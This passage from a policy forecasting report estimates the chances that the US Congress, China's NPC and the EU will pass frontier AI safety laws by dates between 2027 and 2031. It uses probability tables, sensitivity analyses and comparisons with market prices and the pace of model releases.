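| Otherwise passes inside a must-pass bill | 5% | 8% | 8% | 15% |
| Total | 9% | 18% | 19% | 36% |

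Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives an 11 percent chance of a strong law by January 2029 (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.50). In the other 89 percent of cases, there is an 8 percent chance that leaders attach the duties to a defence or spending law, which adds 7 percentage points.

Chains like this often give estimates that are too low, because people forget that success at one step makes the next more likely. A bill with 60 Senate votes would have at least seven Republican supporters, which would make Trump more likely to sign it. The 50 percent chance of his signing in the table already allows for this, and would be lower for a bill that only Democrats supported.

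Historical rates offer a check on the table's forecasts. About 28 percent of House-passed bills that reached the Senate became law in their own right. The table implies a 17 percent chance for a strong AI bill that has passed the House and 32 percent for one of any strength. A strong bill should fall below the historical average because that average includes many uncontroversial bills.

### The combined US forecast

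| Method | Strong law by end of 2027 | Strong law by 3 January 2029 | Any law by end of 2027 | Any law by 3 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-party priorities | 8% | 20% | 16% | 40% |
| Earlier technology laws | 7% | 18% | 15% | 37% |
| Steps in Congress | 9% | 18% | 19% | 36% |
| **Average** | **8%** | **19%** | **17%** | **38%** |
| Reasonable range | 3–18% | 6–35% | 7–30% | 18–55% |

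The three methods give similar forecasts, but they are not independent, because the same judgements about Trump, the Senate and the strength of a likely compromise went into all of them. The ranges are therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the agreement between the methods.

The chance that Congress passes a transparency law but no strong one by January 2029 is the difference between the two averages, or 19 percent. Both forecasts include the last weeks of the current Congress, which probably contribute less than one percentage point.

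### The inputs that matter most

The step-by-step estimate gives an 18 percent chance of a strong law by January 2029. Changing one input at a time shows which judgements affect that figure most.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passes a bill | 45% | 15% | 85% | 21% |
| Senate passes a bill | 20% | 13% | 60% | 23% |
| President signs, or Congress overrides | 20% | 12% | 80% | 24% |
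| Passage inside a must-pass bill | 2% | 13% | 20% | 29% |

The president has more influence than his row shows, because he can also threaten to veto a must-pass bill. If he firmly opposes the duties, the last two inputs might fall to 20 and 2 percent, and the total to 6 percent. If he is willing to accept them, the inputs might rise to 80 and 15 percent, and the total to 30 percent. Nothing else in the calculation changes the total as much. Control of the House matters least, since a House majority was never the main obstacle.

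Ending the filibuster would help less than many supporters of regulation might expect. Suppose it raised the chance of Senate passage to 75 percent, but the chance of a signature fell to 20 percent because Democrats passed the bill with few Republican votes. The overall chance of enactment would be 16 percent, slightly lower than before. Ending the filibuster would help much more under a president who supported the bill.

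The combined forecast for a strong law also depends on the assumption that half of the possible laws would be strong. It would be about 9 percent if that share were one-quarter and about 28 percent if it were three-quarters.

### Comparison with market prices

The market prices discussed earlier are for contracts that expire by early January 2027, so they can't be compared directly with forecasts for later years. In June the prices implied roughly a 10 to 15 percent chance of a qualifying law over the following seven months. If the chance stays constant at the midpoint, 12.5 percent per seven months, it comes to 22 percent over 13 months and 38 percent over 25 months.

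These figures are close to the estimates of 17 and 38 percent for any frontier AI law, but the conversion is only a rough check. The markets' terms were looser, so a price for a frontier AI law should have been lower. On the other hand, the June traders did not know that the Democrats would win both chambers.

Experts mostly give their forecasts in words rather than probabilities. Stanton reports that Democrats could push a bill through over the next few years, despite likely resistance from the White House. Hashim and colleagues call the new bills an "immensely positive sign" but leave open whether Congress will act. Both views roughly fit a 38 percent chance, but they could also fit 20 or 60 percent.

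Legislators have been too optimistic about timing. In June, Trahan said she would not have started work on the draft if she "didn't believe that something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Six months later, her bill had not reached the House floor.

### China: submission and passage

The question for China is whether the NPC or its Standing Committee will adopt a comprehensive AI law. The current legislature's term ends in March 2028, 15 months from now, and no bill has had a first reading.

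Four of the 22 main projects (18 percent) on the Standing Committee's preparatory list in 2025 had a first reading within about a year. The rate for AI may be lower because it is in a general group at the end of the list rather than among the main projects, but it may also be higher because the State Council has promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. If these two factors roughly cancel out, the chance of a first reading for an AI law is 11 percent by the end of June 2027 and 22 percent by the end of February 2028.

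| First reading | Chance | Chance of passage by March 2028 if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to June 2027 | 11% | 35% | 3.9% |
| July 2027 to February 2028 | 11% | 5% | 0.6% |

The total is about 4 percent, with a reasonable range of 1 to 10 percent. The 35 percent is based on how quickly recent technology laws passed. The two fastest took 10 and 11 months from first reading to passage, and a bill read in June would have only nine months. The cross-border corruption law took only ten weeks, but an AI law would affect more agencies and companies.

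For the end of 2030, the same annual rate gives a 46 percent chance of a first reading by December 2029 and another 10 percent during 2030. All five enacted technology laws examined earlier passed within 20 months of their first reading. A bill that arrives by the end of 2029 could therefore have about an 80 percent chance of passing in time, and a later one about 10 percent:

0.46 × 80% + 0.10 × 10% = 38%

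Another way to estimate this is to start from the next five-year plan. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the plan lists an AI law in Category I, where roughly 65 percent of projects become law during the term. If the plan doesn't list it there, the chance of passage during the term is perhaps 25 percent. If 55 percent of successful laws pass by the end of 2030, a little over halfway through the term, the chance of an AI law by then is 27 percent (0.55 × (0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 25%)). Adding the small chance of passage before the new term raises it to 30 percent.

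The average of the two results is 34 percent, with a range of 15 to 60 percent. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about when the first reading will happen. The first calculation gives 23 percent if the annual chance of a first reading is 10 percent instead of 18, and 60 percent if it is 35. Raising the chance of passage after a timely first reading from 80 to 90 percent adds only about five points.

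If half of the plausible versions of the law contain safety duties for frontier developers, the chance of a Chinese frontier AI law by the end of 2030 is about 17 percent.

### The EU: a proposal tabled in 2027

This forecast assumes that the Commission proposes a new frontier-specific law on 1 July 2027, and estimates only how long enactment would then take. Of the ten major digital proposals, 30 percent were enacted within 24 months, 50 percent within 36 and 60 percent within 48. Adding the four other digital laws raises these figures to 43, 64 and 71 percent, but biases them upward because all four passed. The estimates below fall between the two sets.

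| Time after proposal | Date | Estimated chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | July 2029 | 35% |
| 36 months | July 2030 | 57% |
| 48 months | July 2031 | 65% |

The chance reaches 50 percent after about 32 months, around March 2030. A frontier law would cover fewer companies than the AI Act does, and negotiators could build on the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. But governments would have to agree, only a few years after negotiating that chapter, that it was inadequate.

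The proposal date matters because the next European election is due in June 2029. A law proposed in January 2027 would have about 27 months before Parliament's last votes that spring, while one proposed in December 2027 would have about 16. Five of the 14 digital laws and proposals took 22 months or less, and only two took less than 20. A proposal from late 2027 would therefore probably have to wait for the new Parliament, which might add six months or more.

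The form of the proposal matters even more. If the Commission proposed changing a few articles of the AI Act shortly before a deadline, the process could take eight to 12 months, judging by the Digital Omnibus. An ambitious new regulation that divided national governments could take four years or fail. As with earlier digital laws, the Council's position would be the best early indication of how long the proposal would take and whether it would pass.

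### Events that should change the forecasts

The revised US figures in this table come from the step-by-step method. The figures for China are judgements based on the stages that earlier technology laws went through.

| Event | Forecast affected | Present estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes a strong bill | US strong law by January 2029 | 18% | 24% |
| Both chambers pass strong bills | Same | 18% | 47% |
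| Trump endorses a specific strong text | Same | 18% | About 45% |
| Trump threatens to veto any binding duties | Same | 18% | About 6% |
| China's 2027 annual plan schedules an AI bill for first review | Chinese law by end of 2030 | 34% | About 75% |
| Beijing publishes a full draft for comment | Same | 34% | About 65% |
| No Chinese draft or named drafting agency by the end of 2028 | Same | 34% | About 15% |

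Trump's endorsement has such a large effect because it would probably win over Republican senators. The 45 percent estimate is based on a 60 percent chance of Senate passage, a 90 percent chance of a signature and a 20 percent chance that Congress will use a must-pass bill if the separate bill fails.

Time passing without a law is also evidence. If Congress has enacted no strong law by 31 December 2027, the 8 percent chance assigned to that period no longer counts, and the remaining 11 points are divided by the 92 percent chance of reaching that date without one. The forecast for January 2029 would then be 12 percent, and the equivalent figure for any frontier AI law would be 25 percent.

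Another open letter from AI companies, a bill with many sponsors but no hearing, or a fifth yearly promise of legislation from Beijing should change the forecasts little or not at all. A serious AI incident should raise the US forecast mainly if Republican leaders respond by supporting a particular legislative text. September's warnings brought a burst of bipartisan activity, but the Senate talks still stalled before the month ended.

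### Expected delays and the pace of model releases

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 in June, Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude 4 that May, which is about one new version every five months. At that pace, a company would release five more versions before the next Congress ends in January 2029.

The delay continues after enactment. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power to stop a model would be available almost immediately, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Congress passed the act at the end of its term, most duties would begin in mid-2030, after eight or nine new versions. An EU law signed in March 2030 might take a year to apply, as the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models did, and there would have been about ten new versions by then.

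In June, Amodei (2026) made a similar comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that Congress can take several years to act. If he is right, such systems will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The chance of a strong federal law by the end of 2027 is about 8 percent, so the systems would probably arrive first.

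Legislators can reduce the problem by writing rules that do not depend on the abilities of current models. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act ties its coverage to how much a developer spends on AI research. That test should stay useful longer than a list of dangerous capabilities. Emergency powers and a requirement to update safety standards would also help. These measures make a late law more useful, but they do not protect the public in the years before it passes.
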